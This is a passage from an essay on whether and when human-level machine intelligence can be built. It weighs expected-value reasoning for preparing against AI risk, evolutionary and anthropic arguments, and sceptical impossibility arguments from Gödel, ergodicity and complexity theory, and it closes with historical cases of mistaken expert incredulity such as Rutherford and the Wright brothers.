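where $p$ is the probability of the event, $L$ is the loss that the preparation would avert if it happened, and $c$ is the cost. If the cost is 1 and the loss averted is 50, the threshold is $1/50$, or 2%. Someone who puts the event at 5% should prepare even though she thinks it very unlikely, and someone who puts it at 1% should not.

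$L$ is the loss averted, which may be far less than the total loss. A disaster that would cost 500 gives $L = 50$ if the preparation prevents a tenth of the damage, and $L = 0$ if the preparation doesn't work. $p$ has to cover every step leading to the harm. If machine intelligence has a 30% chance of arriving in the period that matters, and a 10% chance of causing the harm if it arrives, then $p$ is 3% and preparing is just worthwhile. A sceptic who halves the chance of arrival gets 1.5%, which is too low to justify preparing. So doubts about feasibility and timing can change what someone ought to do, but only if the expected benefit of preparing was originally close to its cost.

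Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments use AGI forecasts to choose and structure scenarios, and stop treating them as point estimates to optimise around. Defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible and would matter a great deal. Sarma and colleagues also ask forecasters for conditional estimates of how the outlook changes under different policies. A minister can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether anything she does would alter it. They also suggest that planners decide in advance what evidence would make them revise their assumptions, for example AI systems automating more than 50% of AI research. Anthropic's figure of 26% is about half that, if the two figures measure the same thing, which is far from certain.

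Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to giving the probabilities even a supporting role. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity have no suitable set of past cases to draw on, and no theory like the one behind estimates of asteroid impacts. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and nobody can check a forecaster's skill at predicting events that are unique or extremely rare. They also argue, on political grounds, that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that someone's hunch expressed as a percentage doesn't meet that standard.

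The Princeton pair's objection is strongest where the losses are largest. If $L$ is 50,000 and the cost is still 1, the threshold is 0.002%. No one can tell a probability of 0.001% from one of 0.01% by introspection, yet the decision depends on the difference. But if the threshold is 2% and the forecasters' estimates run from 5% to 40%, they all reach the same decision despite disagreeing about the probability. The pair would reply that a range of guesses is still made of guesses, and that the true figure might lie outside it.

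RAND's advice doesn't fully avoid this, because planners can't prepare for everything, and calling a scenario "plausible" puts a rough probability on it. How precise they need to be depends on what they propose to do. Chan and colleagues' proposals, as InfoCom describes them, range from making companies report how much of their research AI does to limiting how fast AI capabilities may grow. Suppose for illustration that each would avert a loss of 50. If reporting costs 0.1, it is worth having at any probability above 0.2%, and it would also produce better evidence about whether the assumption is true. A limit on growth that costs 10 is worth having only if the probability is above 20%, and a government that wanted to impose one would have to defend that estimate to the people it affected.

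## Arguments that it can or cannot be built at all

Hardly anyone in the Cybernews poll thought AGI was impossible to build. The usual arguments that it can be built are that brains are physical objects that think, and that evolution produced them without a designer. A few critics reply with arguments that, if sound, would put the feasibility factor at or near zero.

### Brains as physical systems

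As far as anyone can tell, people think with their brains, and brains are made of ordinary matter. At least one arrangement of matter is therefore intelligent. Someone who accepts this can still doubt that people could build another one, or that a computer could be one.

Arguing from brains to computers requires a further premise. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proposed, in effect, that an idealised computer can compute whatever a person could work out by following a mechanical procedure. This leaves open whether brains work by following procedures. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger claim about nature, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. This is now known as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. Ordinary computers can't simulate quantum systems exactly, so Deutsch introduced the universal quantum computer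 to do so.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, set out the argument that opponents draw from this principle:

1. The human brain is a finite physical system.
2. Physical laws govern how it changes over time.
3. A universal quantum computer can simulate any such system as precisely as anyone likes.

Nothing in principle stops a computer from simulating a brain. HLMI concerns what a machine can do, and although a simulated storm gets nothing wet, a simulated calculator gives correct sums. Likewise, a simulated brain that drafted good contracts would do a lawyer's work whether or not it was conscious.

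Landgrebe and Smith point out that the principle is an unproven conjecture. But the argument doesn't need a perfect simulation. Brains work amid constant random disturbance and lose cells throughout life, so thinking can't depend on the exact position of every particle. Landgrebe and Smith argue that thinking requires the whole system to function, and they cite intoxication and psychiatric illness as cases where partial dysfunction does harm. Yet someone who has drunk a glass of wine can still do most of her job, which suggests that a slightly inaccurate copy of her could too.

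A brain simulation may be possible in principle but not in practice, because it might need more computing power than people could ever assemble, or measurements that nobody could make. Evolution is better evidence about what is possible in practice, because it produced intelligence with finite time and materials.

### Evolution, and the luck of being here

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared machine intelligence to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people managed it. Chalmers stated the argument's premises: evolution produced human intelligence without miracles, and if evolution can do that, people can probably produce machine intelligence before long. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two versions of the argument.

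In one version, engineers rerun evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the animals alive at any one time, mostly insects, have about $10^{25}$ neurons between them. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer would have to run a billion times faster than life:

$$10^{25} \times 10^{3} \times 10^{9} = 10^{37} \text{ operations per second.}$$

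The fastest supercomputer when they wrote managed $10^{16}$. Ordinary computers were gaining a factor of ten every 6.7 years, and at that rate the missing factor of $10^{21}$ would take about 140 years. (Their full range, for different models of a neuron, runs from $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$.)

Engineers could skip much of the work evolution did. Evolution wasn't directed at intelligence, and much of the selection acted on other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems. But Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether the savings would come to 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Starting from $10^{37}$, saving 5 orders of magnitude would leave a task far beyond any computer, while saving 25 would leave one that a graphics card could handle.

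The other version avoids this calculation. It reasons that if a blind process found intelligence, the problem can't be extremely hard, so clever engineers should be able to solve it too. Both versions assume that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve, but a selection effect weakens the evidence for this. Evolved observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, whether it evolves on most planets with life or on one in $10^{1000}$.

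How much this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the question with a coin toss in which God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. You know this, discover that you are in one of the first ten rooms, and have to judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

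Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers there are. (They may be all humans, say, or all evolved intelligent beings, and the choice can matter.) On heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, and on tails 1% are, so

$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.01} = \frac{100}{101}.$$

Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. This makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you see your room number. Seeing the number cancels this advantage and leaves even odds.

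The self-indication assumption, applied to planets, strongly supports the evolutionary argument. If intelligence evolves easily, there are about $10^{1000}$ times as many observers like us as there are if it evolves with difficulty, so the assumption makes easy evolution overwhelmingly probable. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that someone who reasons this way should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence evolves easily, even if the biological evidence favoured the opposite hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one. They acknowledge that some readers will object to settling a biological question while relying so little on biology.

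With self-sampling alone, our own existence is no evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve, because all observers will find that it evolved on their planet. But they won't necessarily find that its ingredients evolved several times, so it still counts as evidence that this happened on Earth. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since separately evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows and elephants also became clever independently. So getting from a primitive nervous system to something like a crow's can't be extremely hard, unless the common ancestor already had some rare and hidden advantage. Crow and octopus brains might also work in ways that don't scale up to human intelligence, just as chess programs didn't scale up into general ones.

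Timing is another source of evidence. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that if intelligence usually took far less than four billion years to evolve, we would be surprisingly late. He concluded that it probably takes much longer than planets last, and that we are one of the rare successes. But his model also limits the number of improbable steps. Call a step hard if the expected wait for it is longer than the planet stays habitable. If $n$ hard steps have to happen in order, and all of them do happen in the time available, the chance that they are finished within a fraction $f$ of that time is about $f^n$. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may have had 1.1 billion habitable years left. For seven hard steps this gives

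$$\left(\frac{4.5}{5.6}\right)^{7} \approx 0.22,$$

close to the 21% that the economist Robin Hanson found. For a hundred steps it gives about 3 in ten billion. So a long series of lucky breaks is very unlikely.

This limits how many hard steps there were, but not how hard each one was. A single step with odds of one in $10^{1000}$ would fit the same record, but it would matter to engineers only if they had to repeat it. If the rare event was the origin of life, they would not have to, because they can supply computers with electricity. Shulman and Bostrom think a difficulty that engineers would face is somewhat more likely to have arisen with early neurons. They conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument, but not severely.

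Engineers also have a finished example to study, which evolution lacked. However improbable the first brain was, people can dissect brains, record from them and copy what they do. The selection effect matters for estimating how hard intelligence is to find by blind search, but it does not weaken the argument from brains.

### Gödel and the fallible mathematician

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts sceptical arguments by the obstacle they allege. A task might be impossible for any computer, take far too long to compute, or be too hard to learn from a feasible amount of data. A network might be unable to represent the solution, or the task might not be computation at all. The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, in books published in 1989 and 1994, argued that mathematicians can do something no computer can.

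They relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules that a computer could apply, and it is consistent if nobody can derive a contradiction from it. For any such system $F$ that covers basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a sentence $G$ that amounts to "there is no proof of $G$ in $F$". If $F$ is consistent, it contains no proof of $G$, and so $G$ is true. The argument against machines then runs:

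1. Suppose a program can prove exactly the arithmetic that a certain mathematician can. What it proves forms a formal system $F$.
2. If $F$ is consistent, the program can't prove $G$.
3. The mathematician can see that $G$ is true.
4. So she can do something that the program can't, which contradicts the supposition.

Since this would work for any program, no program could match her.

Step 3 is the weak one. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* $F$ is consistent, then $G$ is true, and a program can prove that conditional as well as she can. To conclude that $G$ is true, she has to know that $F$ is consistent, and $F$ contains all the arithmetic she could ever prove. Mathematicians are not reliable judges of consistency. Gottlob Frege spent years building a system as a foundation for arithmetic. In 1902, when Frege's second volume was at the printer's, Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that the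 system contained a contradiction.

Turing had answered the objection before Lucas published it, in his 1950 list of objections and again in his 1951 lecture. He granted that any machine would fail to answer some questions that a mathematician could answer. But mathematicians make mistakes, and he thought they couldn't have the ability to find new methods without that risk. Requiring a machine never to err therefore holds it to a standard that mathematicians don't meet. Gödel's theorem also applies only to consistent systems. A machine that guesses, asserts some falsehoods and later withdraws them doesn't produce a consistent system, so the theorem doesn't limit which truths it can reach.

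If human reasoning is computable and consistent, it too has Gödel sentences it can't prove, and nobody would call people unintelligent for that. To exempt people from this limit, a defender of the Gödel argument has to hold that human thought is not computable in the ordinary sense. Penrose does, and Guerzhoy notes that he allows that thought may be a kind of computation no Turing machine can carry out. In that case, people might still build a thinking device that uses the same physics as the brain.

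Even for digital computers, the theorem would rule out very little useful work. A machine could design drugs, run a shipping company and prove new theorems even if it could not prove one enormous sentence about its own program. At most, the argument rules out a machine that exactly matches an idealised mathematician who never errs.

### A future unlike the past

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith are materialists, and they don't claim that the brain's workings would be uncomputable if someone knew them. In their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) and in the October 2026 paper, they argue that nobody can obtain the model that a computer would need. One can put their argument in five steps:

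1. Intelligence is the behaviour of a complex system, the human organism in its surroundings.
2. Complex systems are non-ergodic.
3. If a process is non-ergodic, future cases come from a different distribution than past ones.
4. A program trained on past cases has no guarantee of coping with cases from a different distribution.
5. So training data can never be adequate, and nobody can build AGI.

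A process is ergodic if its states can't be divided into separate regions that it never moves between. As a result, following a single case for long enough gives the same average as looking at every possible case at once. In symbols,

$$\lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T X(t)\,dt = E[X],$$

where the left side is the average of some quantity $X$ over one long history and the right side is its average over all possible histories. Rolling one die ten thousand times and rolling ten thousand dice once both give an average of about 3.5. A process is non-ergodic for $X$ if the two sides differ, or if the average over time never settles down.

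Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from Ole Peters, who studies ergodicity in economics. In each round of a gamble, a coin toss multiplies your wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average growth factor is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6) = 1.05,$$

which looks like a gain of 5% a round. But a single gambler who plays for a long time gets about as many wins as losses, so her typical growth factor per round is

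$$\sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} = \sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949,$$

a loss of about 5%. Two rounds are enough to see why. Starting with $100, the four equally likely results are $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is $110.25, yet three gamblers in four have lost money. After 100 rounds the average is about $13,150, thanks to a few enormous fortunes, and the typical gambler has 52 cents.

So the average across gamblers is a poor guide to what will happen to any one of them, but the gamble can still be learned from data. A program trained on a few thousand rounds would learn the two multipliers and their odds, and could then advise a gambler whose wealth was at a level that never appeared in its data. Wealth is non-ergodic here, but the rule that produces it never changes, so step 3 fails for the example used to illustrate it.

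Landgrebe and Smith reply that the example is simple and doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which lack such regularity. That may be so, but then their argument no longer depends on non-ergodicity. It depends on a separate claim that human life has too few stable patterns for a machine to learn, which the gamble doesn't support.

There is another gap between steps 4 and 5, because having no guarantee of success is different from being certain to fail. Someone who learned to drive in Leeds has no guarantee of coping in Naples, where drivers behave differently, but she usually manages because brakes, steering and momentum work the same way.

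People, too, learn only from the past. Landgrebe and Smith hold that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", an ability they call intelligence. As materialists, they must accept that a physical system can have this ability, so a non-ergodic world can't be enough to rule it out. They argue that machines differ because computers run algorithms, algorithms implement mathematical models, and nobody can construct an adequate model of a complex system. But evolution produced brains without constructing a model of anything, and engineers who train a language model don't first write down how conversation works. Landgrebe and Smith count the trained network as an implicit model, and their whole argument depends on the claim that such a model will always be partial.

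In their October 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith answer three replies from critics, one of which is based on theorems showing that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. They respond that the theorems don't show that training will find the right network, and that they apply only to a fixed function, which a complex system may not have. They are right that being able to represent a solution is different from being able to learn it.

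Against the argument from brain simulation, they say that nobody could measure the state of roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles and everything around them. This is a fair objection to exact simulation, but it doesn't apply to a machine that works in some other way. They add that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one history and couldn't predict an open environment. But an exact simulation of an engineer could do engineering despite these limits. A person also lives only one history and doesn't have to predict the whole environment to count as intelligent.

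The remaining reply to the sceptics is that test scores are rising. The sceptics cite audits that found flaws in prominent tests, but they concede that a flawed test doesn't show that the ability is missing, and that models still achieve more modest scores on tests that resist leaks. Even so, they predict that machines won't cope with sequences of words that aren't in their training material. That is already false if taken literally, since a chatbot can summarise a letter that somebody wrote this morning. If they mean that machines will fail in deeply unfamiliar situations, they may be right, but only experience with machines can show whether they are.

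The argument is strongest against a complete copy of a human mind, because it targets the "total behaviour" of the brain. Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models work, and in a footnote they call language models very effective in software engineering when people review the output carefully. HLMI requires a machine for every task, so a single job with too much novelty would block it. A machine that could do all the other jobs would still be extremely useful.

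### Learning to behave like a person

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make a more mathematical argument for impossibility in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They grant for the sake of argument that thinking is computation, so a machine could do it in principle. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too, and they deny that anyone could produce such a machine in practice by training it on data.

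They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, present or future. The data pair situations with things that people might do in them. She has to find a program, no longer than some limit, that chooses humanlike behaviour slightly more often than chance. If 10 out of 1,000 possible actions would be humanlike in a given situation, chance is 1%. Her method needn't work every time, as long as its probability of success isn't negligible.

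Van Rooij and colleagues claim to prove that this problem is intractable. A method is tractable if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which here is the length $n$ of the description of a situation. For a description of length 100, a method that takes $n^2$ steps needs 10,000, while one that takes $2^n$ steps needs about $10^{30}$, and each extra unit of length doubles that number.

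The proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone gives you examples of strings of 0s and 1s, each with a label of 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program can predict every label, or no short program can do noticeably better than tossing a coin. You have to say which. This sounds easy, but van Rooij and colleagues cite a 2022 result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara that it is intractable. (Such results usually assume, as nearly all specialists believe but nobody has proved, that certain well-known problems have no fast solution.)

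If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, you could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. You would give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviour", run it many times, and test the best resulting program on fresh examples. If the program beat chance, you would answer that a perfect predictor exists, and otherwise that none does. Solving Perfect-vs-Chance quickly is impossible, so she can't have such a method. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and that claims that AGI is inevitable are false.

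Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, found a gap in this reasoning. Dr Ingenia's method had to work on human behaviour, which is highly structured, as when chess players follow the rules of chess. To solve Perfect-vs-Chance, the method has to work on whatever examples that problem supplies, and these may look nothing like human behaviour. A method could therefore be fast on human behaviour but useless for Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case there is no contradiction.

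The proof is valid if the method must be able to learn from any distribution. But then it shows only that some things are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Particular cases can still be easy. For example, nobody has a fast method that breaks every cipher, but schoolchildren can break one that shifts each letter three places along the alphabet.

Guerzhoy also shows that the same reasoning would rule out something machines can already do. Every step of the proof stays the same if human behaviour is replaced with the labels on the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. The proof would then imply that no machine could learn to label the photographs, but a neural network had learned to do so by 2012.

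Repairing the proof would be difficult. It would require either a mathematical definition of humanlike behaviour or an important part of human behaviour that machines can't learn. No machine could learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, but that wouldn't be enough, because nobody needs one to. The repair would also have to account for inductive bias, a learning system's built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. Some networks learn easily from photographs because their design suits images, and another design might suit human behaviour. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that machines can learn human behaviour. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the proof, published his rebuttal in 2026.

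If the theorem did cover human behaviour, it would be hard to explain how children learn to behave like people from a limited sample of what other people do, since the theorem is supposed to hold for every method of learning. A defender could reply that evolution gives children helpful biases to start with. It surely does, but then a learner with the right biases can succeed, and the defender has to show that no engineer could supply them.

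In his taxonomy, Guerzhoy applies the intractability argument to evolution. If producing creatures that use language is intractable, evolution must either have had a fast method that computer scientists believe impossible or have been exponentially lucky. A selection effect makes such luck harder to dismiss, since only the lucky planets have anyone to discuss it. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt the computer scientists. But evolution may have needed neither a fast method nor exponential luck, because intractability concerns how the work grows across a whole family of problems, including the worst ones, and evolution had to solve only one.

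The proof is also about resemblance to people, which is a poor measure of usefulness. A chess program can win with moves no human would consider. Sarma and colleagues define AGI by measurable performance on tasks, and the HLMI question uses a similar standard. A machine could meet either standard by methods nothing like ours.

Yet Dr Ingenia's target is so low that a repaired proof might exclude useful machines too. Suppose one in a billion strings of words is a sensible reply to a request for directions. Chatbots easily beat those odds. Van Rooij and colleagues maintain that existing systems still fall short of the target, that rigorous tests reveal this, and that success in simple situations won't carry over to complex ones. But a result about how the work grows with $n$ doesn't show how large $n$ must be before the work becomes unmanageable, and without that figure it can't support a forecast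 about the next few decades.

### What a disputed proof does to the forecast

Let $s$ be the probability that an impossibility proof is sound and applies to the machine in question, and let $f$ be the probability of feasibility if it doesn't. Then

$$P(\text{feasible}) = (1-s) \times f.$$

With $f = 0.9$ and $s = 0.05$, the probability that machine intelligence is feasible falls to 0.855. The forecaster who gave even odds of arrival by 2050 if it is feasible would lower her overall probability from 0.45 to 0.43. A proof would need an even chance of being right to halve her forecast.

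An impossibility argument needs every step to hold, so $s$ can be small even when each step looks plausible. $s$ must also account for the chance that the argument's conclusion applies to HLMI. Someone who gives Landgrebe and Smith a 10% chance of being right that a complete copy of a mind is impossible, and a 50% chance that this would also rule out HLMI, should set $s$ at 5%. Guerzhoy identified a step that doesn't follow in the proof by van Rooij and colleagues, so $s$ for that proof should be close to zero unless someone repairs it.

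This calculation can count the same doubt twice. A forecaster who started at 0.9 had presumably kept back 10% for obstacles that she couldn't name, and a new proof may just give one of them a name. It is safer to ask how surprising the proof would be if machine intelligence were feasible. Famous questions attract purported proofs whatever the answer is. Suppose a disputed proof was 95% likely to appear if machine intelligence is infeasible and 80% likely if it is feasible. The forecaster's 0.9 becomes

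$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.8}{0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.95} \approx 0.88.$$

A proof that specialists had checked and accepted should change her estimate much more. Suppose such a proof had a 30% chance of appearing if machine intelligence is infeasible and a 1% chance if it is feasible. Her probability that it is feasible would then fall from 0.9 to about 0.23. (All these figures are invented.) An argument that has merely gone unrefuted is much closer to the disputed proof, since critics may not have thought it worth their time.

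In *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, Bui (2025) argues that AGI can't emerge from current kinds of neural network at any scale. Bui also outlines what a genuinely intelligent machine would need, so the argument affects estimates of when AGI could be built but doesn't change the feasibility factor.

Guerzhoy suspects that if anyone ever demonstrates a system with human-level language, it will happen before anyone proves that such a system is possible. Aeroplanes flew before engineers had a good theory of lift. A single working machine would refute any published proof that it could not be built, but failed attempts, however many, could not show that the next one must fail.

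## Arguments from incredulity and when they carry weight

Few people who doubt that machine intelligence will come offer a proof. More often they say that they can't see how anyone could get there from here. Written out in full, the reasoning has three steps:

1. I can't see how anyone could build it.
2. If anyone were going to build it, I would be able to see how.
3. So nobody will build it.

An argument from incredulity depends on the assumption, rarely stated, that the speaker would have spotted a route to machine intelligence if there were one. This is sometimes true. A woman who looks round her kitchen and sees no elephant can be sure there isn't one, but if she sees no mouse she has learned very little. The argument is only as good as the reason for thinking the speaker would have spotted a route.

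Some people see one approach fail and conclude that no approach can work. A reader commenting on computer scientist Newport's blog post *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* complained of meeting many people who think that if language models can't scale up to superintelligence, nothing can reach it.

### The doubts Turing collected

Turing answered nine objections in his 1950 paper, and several of them are essentially arguments from incredulity. The crudest was the "heads in the sand" objection, which holds that thinking machines would be so dreadful that we should hope and believe they can't exist. Turing thought people who felt this way needed consolation more than refutation. How dreadful an outcome would be doesn't affect whether it is possible, though it may affect whether people choose to bring it about. Turing suspected that the feeling influences most people who think about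 the subject, especially intellectuals, because they value thinking highly and base their belief in human superiority on it.

Turing gave more space to "arguments from various disabilities". In these, the doubter grants that machines can do everything mentioned so far but insists that nobody will ever make one do X, where X might be having a sense of humour, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream or doing something really new. He noted that people usually gave no support for such claims. He guessed that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, nearly all of them ugly and good for one narrow job. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

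Generalising from known machines has some value, but it goes wrong when a new machine lacks whatever caused the old limitation. Turing argued that machines behaved in so few ways because they could store so little. Anyone who considered that cause in 1950 could have seen that this particular limit might not last. The Manchester computer of his day held about 165,000 binary digits, and the top iPhone of 2017, with 256 gigabytes, held about 12 million times as much.

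The same induction still appears. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) repeats a remark that the computer scientist Stuart Russell collected from AI researchers: no machine has ever killed millions of people, so, by induction, none ever will.

Turing also noticed that explaining how a machine might do one of these things made little impression, because listeners felt that any such method must be mechanical and therefore rather base. A doubter who reacts like this can reject every claim that a machine could think, by calling the feat unbelievable until someone describes a method and then denying that the method counts as thinking.

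Another objection came from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1842 about the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's unfinished mechanical computer. She said that it had no pretensions to originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing took her to mean that her evidence gave her no reason to expect originality from the machine, not that she had proved it impossible. A stronger version of the objection is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines surprised him very often, mostly because he did his calculations in a hurry.

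His diagnosis of that stronger version applies to incredulity in general. People wrongly assume that as soon as they know a fact, they know all its consequences. If they did, anyone who understood the parts of a computer would at once see everything it could do, and step 2 would be safe. But mathematicians spend careers working out what follows from a few axioms. Turing even allowed for a machine whose builders couldn't satisfactorily describe how it worked, because they had used largely experimental methods. Today's neural networks fit this description quite well.

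### Putting a number on not seeing

Bayes' theorem shows how much step 2 matters. Take an invention that you give an even chance of arriving within thirty years. You then learn that specialists can't see a route to it. Suppose the probability of this is 0.8 if the invention will arrive in time, because most routes are hidden thirty years ahead, and 0.95 if it won't. Then

$$P(\text{arrives} \mid \text{no route seen}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 0.46.$$

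The specialists' doubt has hardly changed the odds. Now take another invention, with an even chance of arriving within two years. If it is that close, somebody has probably built a prototype, so suppose that specialists would see no route with a probability of only 0.2. The answer becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 0.17.$$

These figures are only illustrative. The update depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, so it is small for 0.8 and 0.95 but large for 0.2 and 0.95. For someone outside the field, the probabilities might be 0.97 and 0.99 even at two years, since she would probably see no route either way. Her estimate would fall from 0.50 to 0.49, so she can mostly ignore her failure to see a route.

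With the thirty-year figures, specialists who *do* see a route provide much better evidence than specialists who don't. They would see one 20% of the time if the invention is coming and 5% of the time if it isn't, which raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.8. But this relies on their rarely seeing routes that don't exist, and AI researchers have a poor record there. (Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted in the 1960s that machines would do any work a person can do within twenty years.)

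### Moonshine

The best-known case of mistaken incredulity comes from nuclear physics. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting of British scientists that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking moonshine. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in the newspapers. According to The New York Review of Books, he objected that even Rutherford couldn't know what someone else might invent, which directly disputes step 2.

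Szilard (1968) recalled in *Reminiscences* that he was crossing a street when he thought of a neutron chain reaction. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it could sustain the reaction. One neutron would become two, then four, and about $10^{24}$ after 80 doublings.

Rutherford's argument was sound for one way of getting energy from atoms, but he extended his conclusion to every way. Backreaction (2011), a physics blog, points out that he was discussing reactions set off by a beam of protons from a new accelerator. A nucleus repels protons because both carry a positive charge, so the beam uses far more energy than the few successful hits release. His calculation did not apply to neutrons, which have no charge and which James Chadwick had discovered the year before.

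Szilard couldn't see a complete route to a nuclear chain reaction, and at first he had no idea how to find the element he needed. He suspected beryllium, partly because physicists had published a wrong figure for the mass of helium, but it turned out to be useless. The patent he filed in 1934 mostly described reactions that wouldn't have worked. But he had said exactly what was missing, so he knew what to look for. He thought of testing all 92 known elements but couldn't interest other physicists in the plan. Patrick Blackett told him that he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England, though he might in Russia.

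Chemists in Berlin found only in late 1938 that uranium hit by neutrons produced barium, which Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained as the nucleus splitting. The historian Spencer Weart writes that by then Szilard alone had been concentrating on the problem for more than five years. In the Bayesian calculation, failure to find a route is very weak evidence that none exists when hardly anyone is looking.

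Enrico Fermi's doubts came later and should have carried more weight. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the website of the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how Szilard took the idea of a nuclear chain reaction to the physicist Isidor Rabi, who asked Fermi about it. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Rabi pressed him, he explained that he meant the possibility was remote. By remote, he meant 10%. Rabi replied that 10% isn't remote if you might die of it. In December 1942 Fermi's own team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

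The outcome doesn't show that 10% was a bad estimate, because events with a probability of 10% should happen one time in ten. "Nuts!" was the worse answer because it sounded like a denial, and Rabi had to ask twice to learn that Fermi thought the possibility large enough to plan for. Fermi also had less reason than most to trust that he would notice a route, because in 1934 he had split uranium in his laboratory in Rome without realising it.

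### Fifty years, or two

Before the Wright brothers flew in December 1903, Simon Newcomb, the most famous American astronomer of his day, argued that nobody could make a practical flying machine from known materials and engines. Part of his case was arithmetic. Doubling every dimension of a machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so bigger machines should be harder to keep in the air.

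That is correct as far as it goes. But lift also grows with the square of speed $v$, so the larger machine can fly if

$$4v^2 = 8, \quad\text{which gives}\quad v = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$$

times the speed of the smaller one. Newcomb had given a reason that other people could check, and when they checked it they could see that it made large aircraft harder to build but didn't forbid them.

Wilbur Wright's mistake is more awkward for anyone who trusts specialists, because he was as well placed as anyone alive to see how flight could be achieved. In a 1908 speech in France, he confessed that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that man would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903. He said he had distrusted himself ever since and had avoided making predictions.

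Arthur C. Clarke, the science-fiction writer, sorted such errors into two kinds in a 1962 book on forecasting. In a "failure of nerve", someone has the relevant facts but won't accept what they imply. In a "failure of imagination", someone reasons well from the known facts but doesn't allow for an important one that nobody has discovered yet. Clarke put Newcomb's error in the first group and Rutherford's in the second. The distinction is useful because a critic can find a failure of nerve by checking the argument, as with Newcomb's wings, whereas checking Rutherford's argument could not have revealed fission. A forecaster can allow for undiscovered facts only by being less certain.

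These cases also suggest that 0.2 was too low for the two-year calculation. If specialists fail to see a route half the time when an invention is only two years off, the estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.34 rather than 0.17. But the forecasts by Rutherford, Newcomb and Wright are famous because they were wrong, so they are a bad sample for estimating how often specialists fail to foresee an invention.

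### The denials that nobody remembers

Clarke also proposed a law that when a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is impossible, he is very probably wrong. Testing it would require a list of everything such scientists have called impossible, and nobody has one. People retell the mistakes because they make good stories, but hardly ever mention the cases where the scientist was right.

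Suppose that scientists made 1,000 such denials and that 950 were correct. Suppose also that people remember 40 of the 50 mistakes but only 10 of the 950 correct denials. Then 80% of the denials that anyone remembers are wrong, although the scientists were wrong only 5% of the time. (The numbers are invented.)

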